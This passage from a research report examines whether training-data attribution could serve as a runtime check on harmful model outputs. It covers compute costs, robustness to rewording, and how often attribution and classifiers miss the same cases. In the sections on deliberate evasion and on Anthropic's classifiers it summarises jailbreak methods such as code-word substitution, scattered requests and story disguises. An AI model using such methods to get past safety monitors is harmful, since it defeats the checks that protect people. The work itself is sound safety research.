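To score a response, a computer multiplies every stored number by the matching number in the response's gradient and adds up the results. The 8.2-terabyte store holds 4.1 trillion numbers, so this takes about 8.2 trillion operations, roughly as many as writing the response does. The processor from the earlier example could do them in 0.02 seconds, but a drive that reads 7 gigabytes per second would need almost 20 minutes to read all the stored numbers.

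Batching reduces the reading time per response because the computer can use each number for many responses before discarding it. With 256 responses per batch, the reading time is less than 5 seconds per response. Every user would still wait 20 minutes, because no total is complete until the computer has read the whole store. To shorten the wait, the provider has to divide the store among many drives and read them in parallel. A thousand drives would finish in about 1.2 seconds.

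Choe and colleagues measured the effect of batching using Llama 3 8B and one A100 graphics card. The table converts their speeds into times for a billion tokens of training data, or about 1.9 million passages.

| Method | Responses per batch | Comparisons per second | Time for the batch | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 4 | 12 | 7 days | 44 hours |
| LoGra | 4 | 1,600 | 81 minutes | 20 minutes |
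| LoGra | 256 | 79,000 | 105 minutes | 25 seconds |

EK-FAC is slow because it stores no training gradients and recomputes them for each batch of responses. LoGra takes only 1.3 times as long to process 64 times as many responses, so with the small batch the GPU must have spent most of its time waiting for data.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *LoRIF*. When they ran LoGra on GPT-2 with 1,000 queries, loading gradients took 96 per cent of the 211 seconds. LoGra stores a shortened gradient for each layer as a table. Their own method, LoRIF, approximates that table by the product of one column and one row, so a 64 by 64 table needs 128 numbers instead of 4,096. Together with a less demanding approximation of the Hessian, this cut the time from 211 seconds to 7.

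Li and colleagues then tested two large models on their fine-tuning data, with 1,000 responses per batch. The last column shows how much one extra training step on the top-ranked examples raised the probability of the response.

| Model and fine-tuning examples | Method | Store (GiB) | Seconds per batch | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, 2.2 million | LoGra | 1,639 | 782 | 0.55% |
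| | LoRIF, small store | 81 | 36 | 0.50% |
| | LoRIF, large store | 647 | 470 | 0.99% |
| Apertus 70B, 3.8 million | LoGra | 1,815 | 1,088 | 0.18% |
| | LoRIF, small store | 334 | 223 | 0.26% |
| | LoRIF, large store | 1,335 | 844 | 0.39% |

The times include loading and scoring, but not computing the responses' own gradients. Preparation took about three days on one H200 graphics card for OLMo, and about eight days on two H200s for Apertus.

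The OLMo test took 36 seconds for 1,000 responses, which is fast. But OLMoTrace covers about 3.2 billion documents, roughly 1,400 times as many as the test. If storage and time grew in proportion, even the small store would fill about 125 terabytes, and a batch of 1,000 responses would take 14 hours on the same machine.

### One bit per number

In September 2026, Heo and colleagues reduced storage further. Their method first shortens each gradient using the directions that EK-FAC finds, then picks the combinations of those directions along which the training gradients vary most. It stores only the sign of each resulting number, plus one average size for each weight matrix. For example, the numbers (3, −1, 2, −2) become (+, −, +, −) with an average size of 2. If the response's numbers are (1, 0, 1, −1), the exact score is 7 and the compressed score is 6.

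On GPT-2, the scores from one-bit numbers had a correlation of 0.90 with the scores from 16-bit numbers at 12 kilobytes per example, 0.89 at 24 and 0.92 at 96. When Heo and colleagues applied the same rounding to LoGra, the correlations were 0.60, 0.45 and 0.09. At 96 kilobytes, their method predicted the results of retraining better than any rival compression method at 1,536 kilobytes. At 384 kilobytes, it was nearly as accurate as K-FAC using uncompressed gradients, which take up 162 megabytes.

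The table shows the cost for larger models at 2,048 bits per weight matrix. The last two columns scale the results to a billion examples of about 500 tokens each, processed on B200 graphics cards.

| Model | Full gradient | Compressed gradient | Store for a billion examples | Preparation on one card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2.1 GB | 29 KB | 29 TB | 1.8 years |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.0 GB | 58 KB | 58 TB | 3.2 years |
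| OLMo 2 13B | 25.4 GB | 72 KB | 72 TB | 4.7 years |
| OLMo 2 32B | 62.4 GB | 116 KB | 116 TB | 7.8 years |

A thousand cards would finish the largest job in about three days. The store is over 200 times the 0.5 terabytes in the simple calculation. Heo and colleagues found that storing less than 16 kilobytes per example could match rival methods that stored 100 times as much, but accuracy on the 32-billion-parameter model was still rising at the largest storage sizes they tried.

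Their method also adds a fixed delay to each batch of responses. For the largest model, the matrices that shorten the gradients take up 481 gigabytes. Comparing 100 queries with only 1,000 stored examples took 60 seconds, including the time to load these matrices, so a single response would probably take nearly as long unless the provider kept them in the memory of several cards.

### How OLMoTrace searches trillions of tokens

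OLMoTrace returns results within seconds because it looks for exact wording and so doesn't have to read its whole index. The index is a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Comparing a phrase with the middle entry rules out half the list, and repeating this on the remaining half about 40 times is enough to search trillions of positions.

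Liu and colleagues worked out how a single search can find the longest match starting at any point in a response. Suppose the response continues "heat the leaves slowly over a flame" and no training document contains those words. The search still ends where they would belong in the list, perhaps between "heat the leaves gently" and "heat the leaves until soft". One of these two neighbours must share the longest opening with the response, so the longest match is "heat the leaves".

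The whole process has five steps:

1. Search from every token of the response in parallel and keep the longest matches, leaving out any that lie inside a longer one, cut a word in half or continue into another sentence.
2. Keep the matches that are least likely given how common their tokens are, up to one for every 20 tokens of the response. This favours long matches with unusual words.
3. Retrieve up to ten passages for each match.
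4. Merge overlapping matches, and passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the prompt and response as the query, and colour them by relevance.

The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds for responses of 458 tokens, on a machine with 64 virtual processors, 256 gigabytes of memory, 40 terabytes of solid-state drives and no graphics card. Disk reads are the bottleneck here too. Each token needs about 960 reads (40 steps with two reads each, in each of the index's 12 parts), and the drives can do at most 80,000 per second.

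OLMoTrace therefore shows that a provider can compare live responses with a full training set at modest cost. But it doesn't estimate how a response would change if a document were missing from the training data. Liu and colleagues assume that documents with matching text are likely to be influential, but they don't test this. The search never uses the model's weights, so it would return the same documents if a person had typed the same toxin recipe.

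Guide Labs also avoids influence functions because they require too much computation, and searches by meaning instead. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls the inverse Hessian that influence functions use intractable at the scale of Guide Labs' Steerling models.

### Cheaper designs

A provider could run attribution only on responses that already look suspicious. If a fast filter flags 1 per cent of responses, the average compute for the gradient falls from 6PT to 0.06PT per response, or 3 per cent of the compute used to write the response. The provider could also hold the flagged responses back long enough for a slow search. But attribution could then only clear responses that the filter had wrongly flagged. It would not run on a coded toxin recipe that the filter missed, so it would not be an independent safeguard.

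Tracing only the fine-tuning data also takes much less computation. Reddy and colleagues used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to compute gradients for all 939,343 examples in a popular fine-tuning set, which took about an hour on eight H100 graphics cards. For one of the OLMo models that OLMoTrace covers, the post-training data, which includes the fine-tuning examples, makes up less than 0.04 per cent of all training tokens. A check limited to fine-tuning data might detect that the model had learned to comply with harmful requests, but it couldn't trace knowledge of the toxin that came from pretraining.

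Another option is to train a small model to imitate the influence scores. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trained a text encoder to reproduce the rankings from a larger model's gradients. The encoder scored training examples 35 times faster than the gradient method and remained competitive at filtering toxic data and tracing facts. A runtime check built this way would not need to compute a gradient for the response. But because the encoder's only input is text, it might miss the same coded recipes as an ordinary classifier.

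Storing one average gradient per cluster removes most of the reading. With 100,000 clusters, the store fits in a graphics card's memory, and the card could read it in a fraction of a millisecond. The averaging itself loses no accuracy because the scores are linear in the training gradients, so multiplying the average's score by the number of members gives the cluster's total influence. Developers could also use some of the saved space for longer gradients, since a million numbers per cluster would take only 200 gigabytes. They would still have to compute the members' gradients beforehand, and an alarm would identify a cluster instead of a document.

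### Why a cluster average acts like a linear classifier

Let x be the gradient of the response and m the average gradient of a dangerous cluster. Developers can compute w = H⁻¹m once, before deployment. The check then flags the response if

w · x > t

This check is a linear classifier whose features are the entries of the response's gradient. It multiplies each entry by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. In the two-parameter model from the first section, a cluster of examples like B has m = (0, 1) and w = (0, 2). The gradient of (1, 1) gives a score of 2, so a threshold of 1.5 would flag the response.

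The weights themselves are also close to those of a standard classifier. Fisher's linear discriminant, a method from the 1930s for separating two groups, uses

w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the groups' averages and S describes how the features vary together. Let the first group be the dangerous cluster and the second the training data as a whole. At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient over all the training data is zero, so m₀ disappears. Many attribution methods also approximate the Hessian by the average products of the gradients' entries, which is S when the average gradient is zero. The influence direction is then the discriminant that best separates the dangerous documents from the rest of the training data.

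So developers could instead collect harmful and harmless responses, compute their gradients and fit w to tell the two apart. This would require no extra computation per response. It would probably work better on familiar kinds of harm, because it directly separates harmful responses from harmless ones, whereas the attribution version separates toxicology documents from other documents. Developers might still prefer attribution because it needs no examples of harmful responses and might therefore make different mistakes. The dangerous-share rule uses the same fixed directions, although it is not strictly linear because it sets negative totals to zero and divides by a sum.

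### Who could run the check

Computing the response's gradient requires the model's weights, and building the store also requires the training data. The developer of a closed model has both. A company that runs someone else's downloadable model usually has the weights and its own fine-tuning data, but not the pretraining data. For a fully open model such as OLMo, anyone with enough computing power could run the whole check. An outside auditor who can only send prompts to a closed model could not run any of it.

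Such an auditor might try the gradients of an open model instead, but results from Reddy and colleagues suggest this is risky. They used a Qwen model and a Mistral model that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code, after which both gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They measured how often an insecure training example scored higher than a secure one, where 50 per cent is chance. With Mistral's gradients, the figure was 86.5 per cent for Mistral's own harmful answers and 83.2 per cent for Qwen's. With Qwen's gradients, it was 60.4 per cent for Qwen's own answers but only 24.7 per cent for Mistral's, so the secure examples usually scored higher.

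Substitute gradients did work for the broader task of cleaning training data. Reddy and colleagues used the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to find the fifth of a fine-tuning set most similar to unsafe answers. Removing that fifth lowered the success rate of one type of attack from 38 to 30 per cent on a Llama model and from 48 to 41 per cent on an OLMo model. A substitute model may therefore be good enough for this task, but an auditor could not assume that it traces another model's responses correctly.

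A developer could also give auditors supervised access to the weights and the stored cluster directions without sharing any training documents. The auditors could then measure the miss and false alarm rates on responses they choose. But they would have to trust the developer's claims that the directions came from the real training data and that no dangerous cluster was missing.

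## Whether paraphrase and other rewording hide the sources

A user who wants a toxin recipe can ask for it in Korean, in code words or as a table, but cannot change the data that the model trained on. If the model learned the recipe from a poisons forum, the forum should stay influential however the answer is worded. This is the main reason to hope that attribution could catch responses that a check on the text alone would miss.

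The formula for the influence score supports only part of this argument:

∇L(r)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The Hessian and the training example's gradient are fixed once training ends. But the response's gradient depends on the response's wording, which the user can partly control.

Suppose a model has three parameters. The first mainly affects how well the model predicts the dangerous steps of the recipe, the second words common in texts about the plant, and the third other words. A forum post containing the recipe has the gradient (3, 4, 0).

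| Response | Gradient | Cosine with the post | Influence score of the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe in plain words | (3, 4, 0) | 1.00 | 10 |
| Recipe in code words | (3, 0, 4) | 0.36 | 9 |
| Nurses' leaflet | (0, 4, 3) | 0.64 | 1 |

With the cosine, any threshold low enough to catch the coded recipe would also flag the leaflet. The last column gives the scores if the loss curves 16 times as steeply along the second parameter as along the others, because so much other training text uses that vocabulary. The inverse Hessian then gives less weight to the shared vocabulary, and the coded recipe scores nearly as high as the plain one. A full influence function could therefore find the sources despite rewording that defeats a simple comparison of gradients, but only if content and wording affect different directions in the model and the approximate Hessian can separate them.

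The effect of rewording also depends on which text changes. If the user rewords only the request and the model still answers plainly, an output classifier can check that answer directly, so attribution has no special advantage. A reworded response is harder to handle. The training data can also contain rewordings, such as a blog that retells the forum post, and these belong in the same cluster as the original.

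### Matching words, meanings and gradients

OLMoTrace and similar tools look for identical wording, so they can't match a paraphrase to a source it shares no phrases with. Embedding similarity can still match texts that use synonyms or different sentence structures. But the recipe and the nurses' leaflet are about the same poison, so their embeddings may be close too. Gradient influence should in principle avoid both problems, because it doesn't require the two texts to look alike.

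*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Each method relied on shared words, a separate embedding model, the model's internal states, or its gradients. Methods of the same type agreed moderately on how to rank the training data, while methods of different types agreed little. A good result for embeddings is therefore weak evidence that gradients would do equally well.

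It is also unclear which type is best. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beat gradient methods on some earlier benchmarks and lost to them on others. Its benchmark changes one property of the training data at a time, and both redundant documents and distractors made attribution worse. The blog that retells the forum post is redundant in this sense, and the leaflet is a distractor.

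### Invented articles and reworded questions

A detailed test of rewording comes from Microsoft. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places, events and other things that don't exist, so that a model could learn the facts only from the test documents. They then produced three kinds of variant:

- paraphrases, which keep an article's facts but change its wording and structure
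- retro-generated documents, which put the facts needed for the test questions into a new context
- decoys, which keep the topic, the names and much of the wording, but omit or alter the facts needed for the questions

They trained nine chat models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters on the articles and variants, then asked five short questions about each article. The models had not seen the questions in training. For each answer, a tracing method ranked the documents and scored a hit if the top ten included the original article or a variant with the same facts.

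Li and colleagues tested eleven kinds of text search, based on shared words or embeddings, and two methods of their own. SteerFuse combines embedding search with a comparison between the answer and the model's internal activity as it reads each document. ScoringModel is a small network trained on answers with known sources to rank the supporting document above decoys and other similar texts. The table gives the percentage of hits, averaged over the nine models.

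| How the question was asked | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| With content words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Within a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Among irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The text-search column shows the best result from eleven searches for each model and type of question, which favors text search. Every kind of rewording still lowered the results in every column, and on indirect questions even ScoringModel's hit rate was below one in five. The tracing methods may not be responsible for the whole drop, because a confusing question can lead the model to a wrong answer that no document supports.

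Matching by shared word sequences failed even on plain questions. On Qwen3-8B, one such method found a source for 0.1 per cent of the answers, while picking ten of the 3,537 articles at random would succeed about 0.3 per cent of the time. The answers were often short, though, and short answers share few word sequences with any article.

Some of the results support ignoring what the user wrote. When a search based on BGE, an embedding model, used both the question and Qwen3-8B's answer, replacing words in the question cut its hit rate from 43.1 to 16.6 per cent. When the search used only the answer, the same change raised its hit rate from 30.8 to 43.0 per cent. But on plain questions to Llama-3.1-8B, the answer-only search had a hit rate of 4.3 per cent, against 33.3 per cent with the question included. A check that ignores the request is harder to mislead, but it may have too little information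 to find the sources.

For questions with replaced words, a version of ScoringModel that used only the language model's internal states had more than three times as many hits as one that used only text embeddings. For indirect questions, the text embeddings worked better. A provider would have to train such a scorer on questions about its own documents.

*DataDignity* tests which document supports an answer, not which one caused it. The original article counts as a hit even if the model learned the fact from a paraphrase. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim". They tested no gradient-based methods, and they reworded the questions instead of asking for reworded answers. A method could also rank a decoy first and still score a hit, as long as a real source was in the top ten. A runtime check that made that mistake could block the nurses' leaflet.

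### Paraphrased examples and the model's own answers

Comparing gradients can be a very good way to match a paraphrase to its original. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase 988 prompts and answers from the fine-tuning data of a 1.2-billion-parameter OLMo model. They compared each paraphrase's gradient with those of five training examples that shared many of its words, including the original. The original had the highest cosine similarity 99.3 per cent of the time.

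They then gave the model the paraphrased prompts and had it generate its own answers. The original example came first only 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Using gradients from only part of the model helped slightly. The best type of component, averaged over the layers, reached 25.6 per cent.

The lower figure is the relevant one for a runtime check, as in the *DATE-LM* test with the model's own responses, but it doesn't prove that the gradients were wrong. The model's answer may have differed in content from the training answer, and the original was one example among many. Hinterleitner and colleagues did not retrain the model to test whether the original had influenced the new answer.

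### The same question in another format

GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases probably kept much of the originals' layout, which may have made them easier to match. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated format from content. They put each of five question sets, on subjects from trivia to arithmetic and code, into seven answer formats. The formats fell into three classes: true/false or yes/no, four-option multiple choice, and JSON, a structured data format.

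They computed the gradient of each answer's loss for 64 questions per set and format, then averaged the cosines between the examples in one collection, A, and those in another, B. Noisy gradients lower this average, so they corrected for the noise:

corrected cosine = average cosine between A and B / √(c_A × c_B)

Here c_A and c_B are the average cosines between different examples within each collection. If these are 0.16 and 0.25, an average of 0.08 between the collections becomes 0.08/0.2, or 0.4.

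The corrected cosine was about 0.4 between different subjects in the same class of format, and near zero between examples of the same subject in different classes. The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It also appeared in the examples that LESS, the gradient method from the *DATE-LM* comparison, selected for fine-tuning. When the target was a multiple-choice test, answers consisting of a letter were 3.7 times as common among the selected examples as in the pool.

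If this carries over to longer responses, asking for the toxin recipe as a table could change its gradient more than asking about another poison would. However, a recipe has far more content of its own than an answer such as "B" or "True". The averages also cover 4,096 pairs of examples, of which at most 64 share the same question, so they could easily hide a link between two versions of one question. Kim and colleagues also compared gradients without the inverse Hessian, the part of the formula that could discount format.

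Using the Hessian does not seem to remove the dependence on particular words, at least in small models. Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the top-ranked sentences that K-FAC had correctly found for each grammatical pattern. For the "Which girls ran?" and "The boy hurt himself" patterns, fewer than 3 per cent of these sentences showed the pattern with different words from the query. For the "anymore" pattern, which can also use "ever" or "at all", about 30 per cent did.

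### Reversed word order

The best-known test of how rewording affects influence estimates is in Grosse and colleagues' *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They wrote sentences about invented facts and estimated how much training on each sentence would affect a model's completion of a prompt. One prompt was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", with the completion "Zorald Pfaff".

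Rewording a sentence barely changed its influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came after the description. Changing the meaning lowered the influence. Putting the name first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", also lowered it sharply, even though the fact was the same. Deleting the description of the office did not change the little influence that remained, so that influence came from the name alone. A second invented fact, about the composition of a substance called gleem, showed the same pattern.

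Influence was just as sensitive to order in translation. In a 52-billion-parameter model, a text in which each English sentence was followed by its Mandarin translation had an influence of 0.116 on a new English-to-Mandarin translation. Reversing each pair reduced the influence to 0.030, close to the 0.020 of the Mandarin sentences alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model processes the preceding words from its lower layers upwards, but works out the details of the next word in its upper layers. Processing a name and predicting it may therefore train different parts of the model.

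The low scores may well be correct. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", so a reversed sentence teaches a model little about the original question. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failure to word order rather than a poor grasp of inverse relations. In its experiments, training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. Both studies tested what models learned, and no one appears to have repeated the influence test. Grosse and colleagues caution that full training might generalise across orders in ways the scores don't capture.

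A document that gives the facts in an unhelpful order should get a low score in a runtime check if the model learned little from it. A more serious problem arises when a model recalls the facts in its written reasoning and then rearranges them for the user. The final answer can copy from the reasoning, so its gradient may contain little information about where the model learned the facts. Developers would probably have to score the reasoning as well.

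### Disguised and translated content

Attribution gave better results in larger models when the surface of a text changed. Grosse and colleagues tested code for binary search, a standard way to find an item in a sorted list, written with uninformative variable names. In a model with 810 million parameters, an influential text merely repeated the letters A, B and C. In the 52-billion-parameter model, one of the top texts was a binary search in another programming language, with ordinary variable names.

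They saw a similar trend across languages. They took the ten English texts with the most influence on each of two English queries, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. The English texts had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew steadily with model size, up to 52 billion parameters. This result is encouraging for a check on large models, but it comes from only two queries and doesn't show whether the English texts would outrank unrelated texts written in Korean or Turkish.

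Cross-language influence requires the model to reuse what it learned in one language when it writes in another. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) found that facts generally sit in similar layers of a model whatever the language, which makes such reuse plausible. But this reuse doesn't always happen. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (September 2026) continued training an English model on Persian text. When the researchers removed every mention of the tested facts' subjects from the Persian data and used difficult wrong answers, they found very limited signs that the English facts had carried over.

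According to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), models consistently recall facts in other Latin-script languages when the answer is spelled the same as in English and the model knows the English version. A toxin with the same name in English and French might therefore be easier to trace to English sources than one with a different name in Persian. If the model could not transfer the recipe from English to Persian, a Persian recipe would have to come from Persian sources, and a low score for the English forum would be correct. Developers would then need dangerous clusters in every language the model can write.

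### Deliberate evasion

None of these tests used rewordings chosen to defeat the tracing method. Li and colleagues describe theirs as controlled stress tests, not a full catalogue of attacks. A determined user can try many versions and keep any that get through. If each version had an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping the check, the chance that at least one of 20 would escape is 64 per cent. A provider could reduce this risk by restricting accounts after repeated flags.

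The adaptive attacks on image classifiers described earlier often reduced detection only modestly, but no comparable test seems to exist for a chat model's responses. Someone who controls the training data or the model has more power than an ordinary user and can manipulate the attribution scores, as the attack with specially altered training images showed. Even ordinary users can change the training data if they publish web pages that the developer later collects.

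### Evidence that would confirm the advantage

A convincing test could use a harmless stand-in for the toxin recipe, such as an invented procedure that a model learns from a known cluster of documents. Researchers would collect answers that give the procedure plainly, in paraphrase, in another format and in another language, and answers on the same topic that omit it. They would retrain the model without the cluster to confirm that the reworded answers depended on it. Then they would set the attribution check and an output classifier to the same false alarm rate and measure how much rewording raised each one's miss rate. A smaller rise for attribution would show that it withstood rewording better than the classifier.

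No one appears to have run this test. *DataDignity* provides suitable documents, decoys and questions, but no gradient scores. Hinterleitner and colleagues compared gradients but did not retrain a model or give a false alarm rate. The scores for the invented facts about Astrobia come closest to showing that influence can survive paraphrase, but they are predictions about sentences the model had never trained on.

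## How attribution compares with classifiers, and whether their errors would be independent

Even an attribution check that is robust to rewording adds little if it misses the same harmful responses as the provider's existing classifier. The check has to be independent of that classifier, and "independent" can mean three things.

Organisational independence means that someone other than the developer runs the check. An outside auditor has less reason to choose a lenient threshold. But an auditor who uses the developer's classifier will miss the same toxin recipes as the developer.

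A check is informationally independent of a classifier if it uses information the classifier doesn't have. Attribution probably qualifies, because it uses gradients and training documents while the classifier reads text. But the two can still make the same mistakes. A recipe written in code words could get past the classifier because it contains no suspicious terms, and past the attribution check because the code words change the response's gradient.

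The two checks' errors are statistically independent if a miss by the classifier makes a miss by the attribution check no more likely. Only then can their failure rates be multiplied to give the chance that both fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten safeguards with a failure rate of 10 per cent each would all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they were perfectly correlated.

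### What two checks miss together

Let a be the classifier's miss rate and b the attribution check's. The share of harmful responses that both miss is

joint miss rate = ab + ρ √(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The formula follows from the definition of correlation if each miss counts as 1 and each catch as 0. With miss rates of 5 and 20 per cent, the two checks together miss 1 per cent when ρ is 0 and about 3.6 per cent when ρ is 0.3. The table shows what this means for 1,000 harmful responses.

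| Outcome | Independent | Correlation of 0.3 | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both catch it | 760 | 786 | 800 |
| Only the classifier catches it | 190 | 164 | 150 |
| Only attribution catches it | 40 | 14 | 0 |
| Neither catches it | 10 | 36 | 50 |

Because the two checks have different miss rates, the overlap between their misses reaches its maximum when ρ is only 0.46. A correlation that sounds moderate can therefore mean that the second check catches nothing the first one misses.

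The checks' errors can be correlated without a direct link between the checks. Suppose that a tenth of harmful responses use code words. The classifier misses half of these and none of the others, while the attribution check misses 74 per cent of the coded responses and 14 per cent of the others. Their overall miss rates are still 5 and 20 per cent. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both checks miss the same 3.7 per cent of harmful responses, because each is more likely to miss coded ones.

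Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a safeguard that fails more often if its failures are less correlated with those of the others. By the formula, if two classifiers each miss 5 per cent of harmful outputs and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 2.6 per cent of harmful outputs get past both. With its miss rate of 20 per cent, attribution would be a better addition to the first classifier than the second classifier only if the correlation between its misses and the first classifier's were below about 0.19.

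These are averages over a fixed set of responses, so even with a joint miss rate of 1 per cent, a persistent user may be able to find harmful outputs that both checks miss.

### False alarms among a million responses

Suppose that 100 of a million responses are harmful, and that an attribution check catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 50,000 responses, of which 80 (0.16 per cent) would be harmful. Reviewing each flagged response for one minute would take more than 800 hours.

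Most of those 80 catches would add no protection, because a classifier that misses 5 per cent lets only five of the 100 harmful responses through. Attribution would catch four of these five if its errors were independent of the classifier's, and between one and two if their correlation were 0.3. Each additional catch would come with 12,500 false alarms in the first case and 36,000 in the second.

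A provider could instead act only when both checks flag a response. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of harmless responses and the false alarms are independent, about 25 harmless responses in a million would trigger both. But the system would miss 24 of the 100 harmful responses instead of five. The false alarms may well be correlated too, since a nurses' leaflet about a poison could trigger both checks.

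### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tested its classifiers at unusual length. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. The paper's example for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts advice on purifying controlled chemicals. A language model writes prompts and answers for each category, and further steps translate, paraphrase or disguise them. The researchers then train one classifier on the prompts and another on the answers. After every token, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful and stops the answer if that probability is too high.

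Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model guarded by prototype classifiers. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. No one found one in an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, but the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. A later version blocked 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training, compared with 14 per cent for the model without classifiers. It raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent and refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, though the increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

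Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each classifier adds. On a sample of prompts from the attacks on the prototype, a prompt classifier cut the success rate from about 14 to 2 per cent, and adding an answer classifier cut it to 0.5 per cent. The answer classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the prompt classifier. Testing whether the two made independent errors would require comparing that share with the share the answer classifier stopped among attacks the prompt classifier caught.

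The trial also exposed a software error that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the answer classifier had flagged a response. An attribution check that relied on the same software to stop a response would have failed at the same time.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers got around the earlier system. They scattered a request across harmless-looking text, or had the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words. The second trick is essentially the coded toxin recipe that attribution is supposed to catch. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, which often explains what the substituted words mean. Disguises also make the model's answers worse. Two of the attacks lowered its score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 and 49 per cent.

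The table compares four versions of the system. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The compute column shows how much compute the safeguards alone use, relative to the earlier system.

| Version | Compute | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
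| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The earlier classifier system added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model, but the newest adds less than 1 per cent. For an attribution check, computing the gradient alone takes three times as much arithmetic as writing the response. The newest classifier system also flags about 500 exchanges in a million, a hundredth of the number in the attribution example.

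The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the last three versions with confidence, and Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between trials. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The tests also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they don't show how well the system handles other harms.

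### Probes that read internal activations

The probe in Anthropic's newest version is a linear formula applied to the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it generates text. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

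They tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attempts to get information about weapons, at a threshold where it refused 0.1 per cent of a public set of real conversations. About 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

In the deployed design, the probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent of them to the classifier. The final score for those is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Suppose the threshold is 2 for either check alone and 1.5 for the combined score. A harmful answer that scores 1.8 on the probe and 1.9 on the classifier would pass each check alone, but its combined score of 1.85 triggers the alarm. A harmless answer that scores 2.5 and −1 would trigger a false alarm on the probe alone, but its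 combined score is 0.93, so it passes. An attribution score could be added as a third term, which would cause far fewer false alarms than acting on every attribution flag.

The same experiments provide the closest available evidence on independence. On the jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the small classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores had with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues had trained all of them on similar data, so the difference probably comes from the probe's access to the model's internals. This supports the idea that a check with such access makes partly different mistakes. But the correlation between scores doesn't measure how often two checks miss the same attacks, and attribution would now have to add something to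 a probe as well as to a text classifier.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini, its main language model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained their probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and did not test them on the model's responses. The table compares their preferred probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

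| Test prompts | Type of error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarms | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attack requests | Misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Misses | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Misses | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | Misses | 8.7% | 2.4% |
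| Attacks disguised as stories | Misses | 20.7% | 42.5% |

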